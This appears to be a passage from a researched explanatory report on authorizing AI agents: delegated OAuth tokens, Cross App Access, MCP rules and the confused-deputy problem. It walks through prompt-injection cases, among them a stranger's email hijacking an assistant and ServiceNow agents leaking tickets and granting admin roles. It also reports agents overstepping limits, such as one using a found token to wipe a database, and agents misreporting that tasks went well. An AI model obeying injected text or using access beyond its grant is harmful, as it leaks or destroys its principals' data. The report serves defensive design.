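The company could instead give the shared agent its own identity, with access only to material the whole team may see. This simplifies accountability because the log shows the agent and the agent has an owner. But the agent can do nothing extra for members with wider permissions, and the company has to update the agent's access as the team changes. The log also won't show which member's question prompted a request, though the chat channel will for as long as the company keeps its messages.

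### Agents that work while nobody is there

Some tasks outlast the session of the person who started them. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee by ordering hardware, creating a record in the personnel system and enrolling the person in benefits. Tokens tied to the session of the manager who started the task expire on the first day.

The standards can express this case fairly well. Jones and colleagues say that an exchange will not typically produce a refresh token, but that a server may issue one when the software must work without the user. They ask anyone who builds on the standard to document when servers will do so. The agent can then keep using tokens that name both parties, but it holds a longer-lasting credential. It could instead act under its own identity, which South prefers for tasks of this length.

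The log entries have different meanings. A 3 a.m. entry that reads "sales-manager, via briefing-assistant" correctly records whose authority was used, but it doesn't show whether the sales manager was awake. An investigator used to people working at their desks could easily misread it. South notes that one agent may alternate between acting for a user and acting independently. If so, the agent's developers have to decide which identity each step uses, because the token standard doesn't specify this.

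The agent may also reach a step that the original instruction did not cover. In South's example, the new employee's signing bonus exceeds the policy limit. An OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the agent request approval without a browser. The agent sends a request to the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the approver's phone. The agent can do other work in the meantime, and it receives a token if the approver agrees. The prompt can describe the proposed action, and the approval leaves a record of who decided. Otsuka and colleagues object that this cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take. The objection is sound for routine steps, because people who receive hundreds of prompts start approving them without reading them. It is weaker for a signing bonus, which comes up a few times a year.

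### Human assistants and shared mailboxes

Offices have arguably had these problems for decades. Executives have human assistants who answer mail from the executive's account, and five people may share one support mailbox. In both cases the log identifies the account but not the person using it. The remedy is not new either. When Jones and colleagues illustrated delegation in 2020, the actor in their example was an administrator working on a user's behalf, and the token had the same two fields that an agent's would have. The Cloud Security Alliance, like NIST's specialists, considers the problems old, and attributes the difference to agents' speed and autonomy.

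The sceptic is right about the missing name, at least for a single agent in a single company. But offices could tolerate vague logs because they had other ways to find out what had happened. If a customer receives an odd reply from the support mailbox, a supervisor can ask five people, and one of them will probably remember it and be able to explain it. With an agent, the finance team may have only the records someone kept. Running the agent again may not help because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same prompt can lead to materially different actions from one run to the next.

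The number of users and actions also matters. A shared mailbox has five users whom everyone knows, but anyone who obtains an API key can copy it without limit, and the copies are indistinguishable. In South's example, an agent managing an advertising budget turns one sentence from an analyst into hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to go through with a supervisor from memory.

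The largest difference comes after an investigator has the name. When a person works alone, one log entry usually identifies both who made a change and who decided on it, whereas a delegated token identifies only who made it. If a human assistant raised the Rotterdam discount without asking, the company has found the person who decided to do it and can ask for reasons or take disciplinary action. If "briefing-assistant-0417" raised it, the company still has to work out whether the manager's instruction, the developer's settings or a sentence in the client's email led to the change.

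## Routing agent connections through the identity provider

When the sales manager connected her assistant to the customer database, the company's identity provider logged her sign-in, but the database's authorisation server then issued the assistant's access token without involving the identity provider. The company's central log therefore shows only that she opened an application she opens every day.

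Aaron Parecki, who directs identity standards at Okta, described this to SC Media, a trade publication, as a "massive blind spot". He considers it an old weakness that has become a bigger problem now that agents make so many connections. Most applications don't show their administrators which agents hold tokens, and a company that wants a complete list has to compile it one application at a time. If 300 employees each connect an assistant to six applications, someone has to find 1,800 grants in six vendors' consoles.

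The consent pages also lead people to grant too much access. Changing scope in ordinary OAuth usually requires the user to approve another page, and SC Media reports that most organisations avoid the interruption by granting broad access at the start.

### A signed grant for one application

The leading remedy brings the identity provider into the second half of the procedure. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes this arrangement, which Okta markets as Cross App Access. The identity provider issues a short-lived signed message, the grant, stating that a particular assistant may act for a particular user at one named application.

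The arrangement has preconditions. The assistant and the application must both already rely on the company's identity provider for SSO. The assistant also needs its own registration at the application's authorisation server, and an administrator has to have approved the assistant to act for users there, with a set list of scopes. The connection then takes four steps:

1. The manager signs in to her assistant through SSO, and the assistant keeps the ID Token.
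2. The assistant sends the ID Token to the identity provider through token exchange and asks for a grant for the customer database. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs one.
3. The assistant presents the grant to the database's authorisation server and receives an access token.
4. The assistant uses the access token to read or change records.

The assistant cannot simply show its ID Token to the database, because an ID Token is meant only for the application it names and for the identity provider that issued it. The grant names the database's authorisation server instead. Its contents might look like this, simplified from the draft's examples:

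```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "aud": "customer-database-login",
  "client_id": "briefing-assistant",
  "scope": "accounts.read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a3"
}
```

The "iat" field is the time of issue and "jti" is a unique identifier. This grant expires after five minutes. Three parties make checks before the assistant sees a customer record:

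| Who checks | What they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The identity provider, before it signs the grant | The ID Token is valid and belongs to the assistant that sent it, and policy lets this assistant act for this user at this application | Refuse, allow fewer scopes, or demand a fresh or stronger sign-in |
| The application's authorisation server, before it issues the access token | A trusted identity provider signed the grant for this server alone, the grant is still valid, the assistant has authenticated and matches "client_id", and the user has an account | Refuse, allow fewer scopes, and set how long the access token lasts |
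| The application, at each request | The access token is valid and covers the action | Refuse |

The application therefore still decides what to allow and issues its own tokens. Parecki told SC Media that this was partly a practical choice. Most enterprise applications already run an OAuth server, and adding another grant type to it is much less work than building something new.

Under the draft, the database's server should not issue a refresh token, so the assistant has to ask the identity provider for a new grant when the old one expires. The identity provider can issue its own refresh token, so the assistant may be able to renew access while the manager is on holiday, but the company can now refuse any renewal.

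The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but an access token that the application has already issued stays valid for the lifetime the application set, unless the application has some other way to cancel it. MCP's documentation for its version of the scheme therefore overstates the effect of revocation at the identity provider when it says this happens "immediately across all MCP clients". In the examples that Parecki and colleagues give, the access token lasts 24 hours. With that setting, an assistant could go on reading customer records for up to 24 hours after the company dismissed its user.

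### What the draft leaves open

The grant is still a draft. Parecki's *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (2025) began as an individual proposal, and the IETF's OAuth working group issued a call to adopt it that August. The working group's current version dates from 21 May 2026 and expires on 22 November unless the group publishes another. It still contains a "TBD" about how best to handle a demand for stronger sign-in. Vendors have already built products on the draft and may have to change them if the text changes.

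The draft's security section recommends the grant only for confidential clients, meaning programs that can keep a secret. The application needs that secret to confirm that the assistant presenting a grant is the one named in it. A program installed on a laptop usually can't keep one, since anyone with a copy could extract it. The draft recommends the ordinary consent page for these programs, which brings back the gap. However, an appendix sketches how email programs with no prior registration at either server could use the grant, without explaining how they would authenticate.

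The draft also doesn't require the grant to identify the agent. Parecki and colleagues allow the "act" field but set no rules for filling it in, and they write that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. They leave the rules to later extensions because careless rules could let a program pair a valid token for the manager with a token for an unrelated agent and obtain a grant that overstates what that agent may do. Until someone settles those rules, a company can route every connection through its identity provider and still be unable to tell which run of the assistant changed the Rotterdam discount.

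The grant also covers only one step in a chain of agents. If an application that has accepted a grant needs data from a second application, it must not reuse that grant but must get a new one from an identity provider that the second application trusts. This prevents a grant from being used more widely than the company intended. But it also means that a chain reaching an outside law firm's systems depends on the firm's applications trusting a suitable identity provider, which they may have no reason to do.

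The draft offers some protection against theft by letting the assistant tie the grant to a cryptographic key. Anyone presenting the grant then has to prove that they hold the key. An identity provider that doesn't support this may ignore the request without returning an error, so Parecki and colleagues advise the assistant to inspect the grant it gets back.

### How the grant entered MCP

In June 2025, Okta (2025) explained Cross App Access to developers, and *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed it for MCP. The proposal became an official extension, which Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documents. The steps are the same, with an MCP server in place of the customer database. Administrators keep a list of approved servers at the identity provider and decide which groups of employees may use each one. When this extension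 is in use, an MCP client (the part of an assistant that connects to servers) must not send the user to the server's own consent page.

The extension is opt-in. Where it is not enabled, MCP's core rules apply, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the July 2026 version. It makes authorisation optional, so a server that requires no token still complies with the standard. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the authorisation rules. Servers that run as a program on the user's own computer should not follow them, and should instead take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings passed to a program when it starts.

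For servers that do use authorisation, the central rule ties each token to one server. A client must state which server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token issued for another. If the server needs data from an application behind it, it must use a separate token and not forward the one it received.

Suppose the manager's assistant connects to a small vendor's meeting-notes server and to the customer database. If one token worked at both, anyone who ran the notes server, or broke into it, could use the token to read customer records as the manager. With a separate token for each server, they could reach only the notes. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the server a token is for in June 2025, before the latest revision. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that naming the server ties the token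 to it only when the authorisation server supports the feature.

Other rules protect the connection while a client is setting it up. A client must create a one-time secret before it asks for a code, and show the secret when it exchanges the code for a token, so a stolen code is useless by itself. The July version also requires a client to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names one. Without this check, an attacker who controls one of the many authorisation servers an assistant uses could trick the assistant into handing over a code issued by a legitimate server.

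The July version partly fixes the problem of untraceable clients that South criticised. MCP now discourages automatic registration and keeps it only for older servers. The preferred method identifies a client by a web address where its developer publishes a description, so a server can at least identify the domain behind the client. This is weaker for programs on a laptop, because another program on the same machine can claim the same description. Under MCP, authorisation servers should warn users about such cases.

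The rules on scope are less strict. Clients should start with few scopes and ask for more when a server refuses a request. Each time they ask, they should include the scopes they already have so that they don't lose them. An assistant that handles varied tasks over a week may therefore end up with much broader access than it started with, even if each request for more was reasonable.

### Putting agents in the company directory

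The grant records that an assistant may act for a user. Companies also want a list of their agents, and the identity vendors now offer one. In August 2026, Okta released Agent SSO, which is included in its standard SSO plans (Okta, 2026). When an agent that supports Cross App Access connects to an application, Okta registers it in the same directory as the company's employees, and administrators can then assign or remove its access from the same console.

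Okta's support page describes a more manual process, in which an administrator registers the agent as a workload principal and connects it to each application. The standard plan doesn't include assigning a human owner to the agent, which requires one of two further Okta products. Agent SSO can therefore identify an agent in the log without recording who is responsible for it.

Microsoft announced a counterpart, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025. It is designed to automatically create an entry in a company's directory for each agent built with Microsoft's own tools, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. This registers an agent before it has connected to anything, if its developer used a participating tool. Okta's method can cover an agent that another company built, but only if the agent and the application both support Cross App Access.

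### Adoption so far

Most of what is known about adoption comes from Okta. In June 2026 Okta (2026) listed more than 25 early adopters. Five of them (Claude, Cursor, Docker, Visual Studio Code and Zoom) request data. Others, including Slack, Atlassian, Asana and Figma, hold the data, and the rest supply identity services and gateways. Anthropic was running a trial with joint customers such as HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow. MCP's official development kits supported the extension in TypeScript and Java, and Python support was in progress.

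By August, Okta's catalogue offered ready-made integrations for 14 vendors. The sales manager could use Slack for team chat, and Atlassian or Notion for documents. None of the 14 is a mail or calendar service or mainly sells the kind of customer database she uses, so her assistant would still reach much of her work by other routes. A company can also connect its own applications if they support the protocol.

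Parecki described "rapid adoption" in a 2026 statement published by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP. But SC Media, reporting from Okta's conference in September, wrote that companies were adopting the protocol slowly. Both descriptions may be fair, since 25 vendors in a year is quick for a standard still in draft but few compared with the hundreds of applications a large company may use. The published figures count vendors that support the protocol, not how many companies have switched it on or what share of their agents' connections go through it. Okta acknowledged in its August release that most agents still reach company data through fixed API keys, individual OAuth grants and custom integrations.

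### Connections that still bypass the identity provider

The Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption of the extension says it is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the server all support it. If one doesn't, the assistant falls back on an older method. Parecki and colleagues describe this fallback as normal behaviour for an agent. The agent checks whether the application accepts grants and, if not, sends the user to the application's consent page.

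Switching on the new route therefore does not close the old one. If the company approves the assistant for Slack through its identity provider, an employee could still connect another assistant to Slack through the ordinary consent page, and the identity provider would log only her sign-in. To prevent this, an administrator has to restrict such connections inside each application that allows it. The company gets a complete record only after doing the application-by-application work that the scheme was meant to replace, though only once per application.

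Agents on an employee's laptop are harder to route through the identity provider. If a developer's coding agent starts a local MCP server, the server can read an API key from the laptop's settings, which follows MCP's rules for local programs. The application then receives a valid key without involving the identity provider. An agent that controls the developer's browser also bypasses the identity provider, because it works inside a session she has already opened.

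Vendors respond to this problem with detection. Okta's separate product, Okta for AI Agents, looks for unregistered agents through browsers, laptops and network traffic, and SC Media reported in September that detection on laptops would arrive within the quarter. Detection can show that an agent is running on a laptop, but it doesn't route the agent's requests through the identity provider. Someone then has to register the agent, replace its credentials or block it, and an agent that uses a browser session has no credential of its own to replace.

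### More trust in one provider

In the ordinary OAuth procedure, the manager approves each connection and the application relies on her approval. With the grant, the application relies on the identity provider to establish both her identity and her authority, and the draft does not require the application to ask her again. An attacker who took over an administrator's account at the identity provider could approve a malicious assistant for the whole company, and no employee would see a consent page that might make her suspicious. An accidental error in a policy would also affect the whole company.

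How much this adds to the risk is debatable, because an attacker who controls the identity provider can already sign in to most of the company's applications as anyone. The draft also requires whoever presents a grant to authenticate as the assistant it names, so a forged grant is not enough by itself. The application can also refuse a grant or allow less than it permits. These safeguards help only if applications use them, and a vendor that wants connections to be easy may accept whatever the identity provider approves.

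Parecki (2026) welcomed Anthropic's trial because employees no longer have to connect each server by hand. Once an employee logs in to Claude from Okta, "all the preconfigured MCP servers are already connected". But this change in who consents also means that an assistant may start with every connection its user's group is allowed, including those she would never have set up. The sales manager might not have bothered to connect the code repository. If policy allows her group to use it, an attacker whose email hijacks her assistant on its first day can now reach source code too. A careful administrator would approve fewer servers for each group, but would then face complaints from people whose assistant can't do something they need.

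Parecki works for Okta and Campbell for Ping Identity. Both companies sell identity providers, which the scheme makes more valuable. But any vendor can implement it, and the open-source identity provider Keycloak is adding support, so a company is not tied to Okta, though it does become more dependent on whichever provider it chooses.

### After the token is issued

The identity provider's role ends when the assistant receives its access token. InfoQ (2026) reports that the guide to the MCP extension warns that the extension does not authorise individual actions, and that companies need their own controls on what an agent does inside a system. Aptible's *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* quotes the extension's specification to the same effect. A company can see from its identity provider that a token was issued, but not the traffic between the assistant and the server. Aptible,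 a cloud-hosting company, runs its own MCP gateway, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the specification it quotes supports the point.

The protocol by itself cannot log every action an agent takes, although Okta promised in its June release that "every action is logged" and described a central record of those actions. SiliconANGLE's *Okta expands Cross App Access ecosystem to secure AI agent connections* (2026) repeated the claim about logging. A record of which accounts the assistant read would have to come from the database's log or from a gateway between the assistant and the database. Okta's August release is more exact. Its table comparing two Okta products lists "N/A" for Agent SSO under "What can they do?", and Okta sells that kind of control in the other product.

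## Valid permission used for someone else's purpose

The customer database can check whether the assistant's token allows it to read the discount table, but not whether the sales manager wanted the assistant to read it. Long before AI agents, a program could end up using its valid permissions for someone who lacked them.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler record statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in a system directory, and gave it permission to write to any file there.

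The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Checking identity did not help, because the operating system had correctly identified the compiler as the caller, and the compiler had permission to write there. But the user had chosen the file, and he had no right to it. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler could not specify which one it was relying on for a particular file. Security specialists now use Hardy's term, confused deputy, for any program with legitimate authority that is led by someone without that authority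 to use it for them.

The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not reject every file in the system directory, because some users had legitimate access to it. Rejecting only the billing file would mean changing the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare then let programs declare whose authority they were using for each request, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system also controlled access to things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. Users would then pass the compiler a capability for their output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

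### Instructions from a stranger's email

The assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the sales manager's authority, and a stranger sends her an email instructing it to reply with the discount table. The mail system correctly lets the assistant read her mail and send a reply, and the database correctly lets it read the table. The stranger could not have gotten this access from either system directly.

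*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. It proposes limiting the agent to actions that every member of the chain is allowed to take. This limit would have protected the salary data of the finance chief's colleagues only if the people reading the channel counted as part of the chain. It would not protect the discount table, because the stranger never delegated anything. The chain in that case contains only the manager and her assistant, and both may read the table and send email.

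Unlike a language model, Hardy's compiler at Tymshare always did what its code specified, so a programmer could find where the two authorities mixed and separate them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, doubts that this is possible with a language model. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless website runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channels for commands and other text.

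Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark the untrusted part of the input, or scan for known attacks. David C expects these methods to reduce the risk without eliminating it, and calls language models "inherently confusable". He is judging current models, so this doesn't prove that future ones will have the same weakness. He endorses a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading, which is close to Tymshare's way of declaring whose authority applies. Under this rule, the assistant preparing the Rotterdam briefing would lose access to the customer database as soon as it opened the client's email, but the manager asked for a briefing that draws on both.

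### Why stronger sign-in does not reach this case

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as the prompt on the manager's phone. She really is the person signing in, so she passes. Conditional access, Microsoft's name for policies that also consider circumstances such as the device, the location and signs of a compromised account, has a similar limit. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that its identity provider evaluates these policies each time software requests an access token. A Monday morning might go like this:

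1. At 9:00 the manager signs in from her office laptop and confirms the prompt.
2. At 9:05 the assistant gets tokens for her mail and the customer database. The policies find nothing wrong with her account, device or location.
3. At 9:20 the assistant opens the stranger's email.
4. At 9:21 it reads the discount table with the token it already has, and sends the table in a reply.

The assistant requests no token after 9:05, so no policy runs. A check at 9:20 would probably have passed anyway, because the signals all concern the manager. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, Microsoft applies the policies to the user, not the agent, and uses the network location where the user signed in, regardless of where the agent runs. Even if the company required a new phone prompt for price data, the manager would probably approve it, since she expects the assistant to work on her briefing. Frequent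 prompts make careless approval more likely, and Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST note that attackers already exploit this by sending people sign-in prompts until they approve one.

Conditional access policies can do slightly more when an agent works under its own identity, because an administrator can block the agent, but only after Microsoft's risk detection has flagged it. The policies are more useful for keeping agents out of particular applications in advance, even when the agents act for users who have access, which limits what a hijacked assistant can reach.

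### Phishing, malware and malicious applications

Security teams already deal with attackers who work through an employee's access. Three familiar attacks resemble the hijacked assistant in some respects:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the identity provider records | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for a password | An employee who types it into a fake page | A new sign-in, often from an unfamiliar device | Phishing-resistant sign-in, and rules on device and location |
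| Malware in the user's session | Malicious code on her computer | Nothing unusual | Tools that find and remove the code |
| A malicious OAuth application | An employee who approves its consent page | Often just her usual sign-in | A list of approved applications, and cancelling the attacker's token |
| Injected instructions | Text in a place the assistant will read | Nothing unusual | Limits on what the assistant can do |

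Phishing also relies on a deceptive message from outside, but a phisher wants a credential to use from their own computer, which gives the company a chance to notice. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) separates the two threats for this reason, describing the hijacked assistant's case this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Tying a token to one program stops a thief from using it elsewhere, but the hijacked assistant uses its own token from its own machine, so it can still send the table out.

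Malware is the closest match to injected instructions. It works inside a session that the user has opened, so it gets past multi-factor authentication, and the logs record its actions under her name. Hardy called Trojan horses, programs that use the authority of whoever runs them for their author's ends, the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. With injected instructions, however, the company has approved the program, and an investigator who searches the laptop will find no malicious code to remove, although the instructions may remain in the assistant's memory. The attacker also has less control than with malware, because the model may ignore the injected text. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a company that logs failed tool calls may get an early warning.

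A malicious OAuth application also holds a valid token without having stolen a password. The identity provider can block that application if an administrator keeps a list of approved ones, because the attacker's won't be on it. The list doesn't stop an injected email, which arrives through an approved application. Cutting off the assistant would also take a working tool away from employees.

Together these comparisons suggest that a familiar attacker has a new way in. He needs to get some text in front of the assistant, which he can do with an email, a support ticket or a shared document. He does not need the manager to make a mistake or her computer to run his code.

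### ServiceNow's agents

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested ServiceNow, whose software companies use to handle IT problems and other internal requests. ServiceNow's Now Assist product adds AI agents that can find one another and share work. Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and put instructions in the text of one of that user's tickets. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, but it enlisted a second agent that could change records, and confidential text from another ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's ticket.

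ServiceNow's access rules correctly blocked the user from opening the confidential ticket directly. But by default, the agents run with the permissions of the person who started them, who in this case was the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on in all of these tests.

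This was a researcher's test, and Costello describes no criminal use. ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello partly agrees. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but the result of default settings. By default, agents deployed to the same place joined one team and could find each other. He recommends giving each team only the agents for one task and requiring a person to approve any tool that changes records or sends email. AppOmni sells monitoring for such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but most of this advice costs nothing to follow.

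The case supports both sides of the argument over whether good configuration is enough. Better settings would have greatly limited the damage, but none would have stopped the first agent from following instructions in a ticket it was supposed to read.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Companies that build their own agents often start from a framework, a software library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. It tests whether each framework checks that the model's specific request, including its values, is allowed before carrying it out.

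All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the values the model fills in are approved. Suppose one tool changes the bank account that receives a shop's payments. The framework confirms that the tool exists and, in common cases, that the account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would have the right format too. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a fixed malicious request to a simulated payment system. LangChain's default code carried out the request, while a separate check against a list of approved accounts refused the same one.

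Whether this is a flaw in the frameworks is debatable. Libraries that connect programs to databases do not usually decide who may read which row either, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as documented design choices that leave the check to developers, not as vulnerabilities. The audit did not cover Stripe's hosted service, which may add checks of its own. An application behind a tool can also enforce its own rules, so the gap matters most when the tool holds a powerful shared key. The customer database would still apply the sales manager's permissions to her assistant, but those include access to the discount table.

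Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached a similar result for LangGraph and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. MCP did somewhat better because its tokens work at only one server, but it still did not address the confused deputy problem. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and judged the others from their code or specifications. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product meant to address such problems.

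These gaps matter because some models often act on injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion benchmark of 27 models. The fifteen flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 19% of trials on average, and the twelve cheaper models, which a company might choose for processing large volumes of email, did so in 60%. Rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28% to 100% when the injected request looked like a necessary part of the user's task.

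These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. One person wrote the scenarios, each had a single exchange, and the comparison between cheap and flagship models has no confidence intervals. The figures are a poor guide to how often a particular company's assistant would obey a stranger, but they suggest that a company should test the model it plans to use, because choosing a cheaper one could greatly increase the risk.

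### When nobody is attacking

An agent can also depart from its user's wishes without outside influence. Suppose the assistant cannot open the code repository while preparing the Rotterdam briefing, finds a colleague's access key in a chat thread, and uses it. It is pursuing the goal the manager set, but with authority she never gave it, and the repository receives a valid key. The assistant isn't a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because no outsider is directing it.

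Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder says that a coding agent on a routine task used a token from an unrelated file to delete the company's production database and backups, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. In October, India's computer emergency response team disclosed that AI developers' models had exceeded their assigned tasks during research and accessed Indian organisations' business records. None of those organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved, though the count does not show how often agents cause harm.

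An agent can exceed what the company's systems permit, or stay within those limits but exceed what its user asked for. The assistant that picks up a colleague's key does the first, and companies can make that harder by keeping keys out of chat threads and files. But if the assistant decides while writing the briefing that two customer records are duplicates, and deletes one, it has used only the manager's own permissions, so the database allows the deletion.

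### A new adversary or an unreliable insider

*AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) groups agents with employees because both work with legitimate credentials. The comparison is useful because companies already know that signing in does not make someone trustworthy, but it fits less well for judgement. Vakaris Noreika of the security company NordLayer, quoted in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, points out that security controls cover only the cases someone foresaw. Employees fill many of the gaps with training and common sense. Most would know not to use a colleague's key they found in a chat thread, even if no rule covered it. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent doesn't reliably understand such boundaries because it is optimising for completing its task.

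An unreliable insider is enough to explain the documented office cases, including the deleted database, without assuming that the agent had hostile aims. In the case of the hijacked assistant, the stranger who wrote the email gains an insider that reads everything sent to it and may follow his instructions.

Even so, companies should follow the more hostile view in one respect and not rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Cragg says that agents sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went well. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot edit.

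Dantuluri and Sundi would go further and assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, then judge a system by what the agent could still do. A company using this standard can decide how much access to give an agent without first determining whether it is hijacked, mistaken or hostile. But few assistants useful to the sales manager would pass, since any that can look up prices and send email could leak the discount table.

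## Permissions cut to the task and checked outside the model

Dantuluri and Sundi propose that if an attacker may control everything a model produces, the model must not influence what its agent may do. A company that accepts this standard has to keep each agent's permissions where the model cannot change them and check every request in software the model does not run. It also has to keep the permissions narrow, because a hijacked agent can use all of them.

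If the company lets the sales manager's assistant request whatever access it thinks a task needs, a stranger's email that persuades the assistant to send out the discount table can also persuade it to request access to the table. Mellafe Zuvic calls this design circular. His rule excludes any policy that comes from a model's output, even one drafted with the model long before the agent started work. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same idea to single requests. Its monitor takes the purpose of the task and the destination of each tool from trusted records, and ignores any claim to authority in the text that the model fills in.

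Somebody still has to decide that a client briefing needs the calendar but not the payroll system, and the manager won't write rules for every request she makes. One compromise is to let software derive the rules only from material the company has marked as trusted, such as the manager's own instruction, so that a stranger's email has no influence on them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called Conseca that works this way. If a model derives the rules, it can still misread what the manager meant, and Mellafe Zuvic's rule would not let a model derive them at all.

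### Permission to send one summary to one person

After the Rotterdam meeting, the manager asks her assistant to send a summary, S, to Alice, the client's buyer. Zhou and Zhang use nearly the same example. With ordinary OAuth, the assistant holds a token with a scope such as "mail.send", which lets it send any message to anyone.

In *Agentic JWT*, Goswami (2025) explains why scopes stay this broad. Developers define scopes in advance and can't prepare one for every combination of calls an agent might make, so several agents inside one program often share a single coarse scope. He compares a scope to permission to enter a building when the visitor only has a meeting in one room. His remedy ties each token to a step in a workflow that the identity provider has approved, which suits a monthly invoice run better than a new request from the manager. Goswami has applied for a patent on the method.

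An extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for something more exact than a scope. The request contains a structured description, and the application's developers choose its fields. For the mail system it might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "outgoing_mail",
      "actions": ["send"],
      "recipient": "contact-alice",
      "body_sha256": "5f2c81d09ae4",
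      "max_uses": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The "body_sha256" field holds a fingerprint of the summary, a short value that changes if anyone alters a word (shortened here). Whatever enforces the permission then has to compare the contents of each request with these fields. This table shows which requests would pass under a broad permission, a narrower one and the exact one:

| The assistant asks to send | With "mail.send" | With "only to Alice" | With "S, to Alice, once" |
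|---|---|---|---|
| S to Alice | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| S to Bob, a stranger | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The discount table to Alice | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| S to Alice a second time | Passes | Passes | Fails |

*Agenra* (2026), a research language for such rules, implements the strictest column. A reviewer approves one exact message to one recipient for one use, and the system refuses any request with a different message or recipient. The paper includes a proof that no protected call can go ahead without a matching, unused approval. A failed call still uses up its approval, so if the mail server times out, the manager has to approve the message again.

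The exact permission can be granted only once S exists. If the manager instead permits "whatever summary the assistant writes", a hijacked assistant can copy the discount table into the summary. Checking where a value came from solves part of this problem. *ToolFence* (2026) requires a sensitive value, such as an address, to appear in the output of a named tool during the current session, and refuses the call if that tool has not run. The company could require recipients to come from the customer database's contact field, so an address in a stranger's email would not count. The body of a message is harder to check because the model composes it. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* does not detect arbitrary paraphrases, so an assistant that described the discounts in its own words could get past it. Information-flow control addresses this problem by tracking data after an agent has read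 it.

### Restrictions that get lost on the way

A company can write the right rule and still not enforce it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the policy correctly specifies the summary and the recipient, but the system that issues the credential reduces both to a general permission to send mail. The mail system finds the credential valid and would deliver the message to either Bob or Alice.

They express the requirement as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the policy that someone approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α restates the effects in the policy's own terms, so that "a message left the server for this address" becomes "S went to Bob". The formula requires the policy to permit every effect that the controls allow. If the policy forbids sending S to Bob but the controls allow that, the controls violate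 the requirement even if no agent ever sends S to him. A company that tests its agents only by watching what they do would miss this.

If the mail system supports only the "mail.send" permission, a gateway in front of it has to enforce any narrower limits. Only the gateway should hold the mail token, because a hijacked assistant with its own copy could call the mail system directly. An assistant that can also operate the manager's browser could still avoid the gateway by typing the message into her webmail. The gateway can query the decision service through AuthZEN, a standard interface from the OpenID Foundation that NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo list among the helpful developments.

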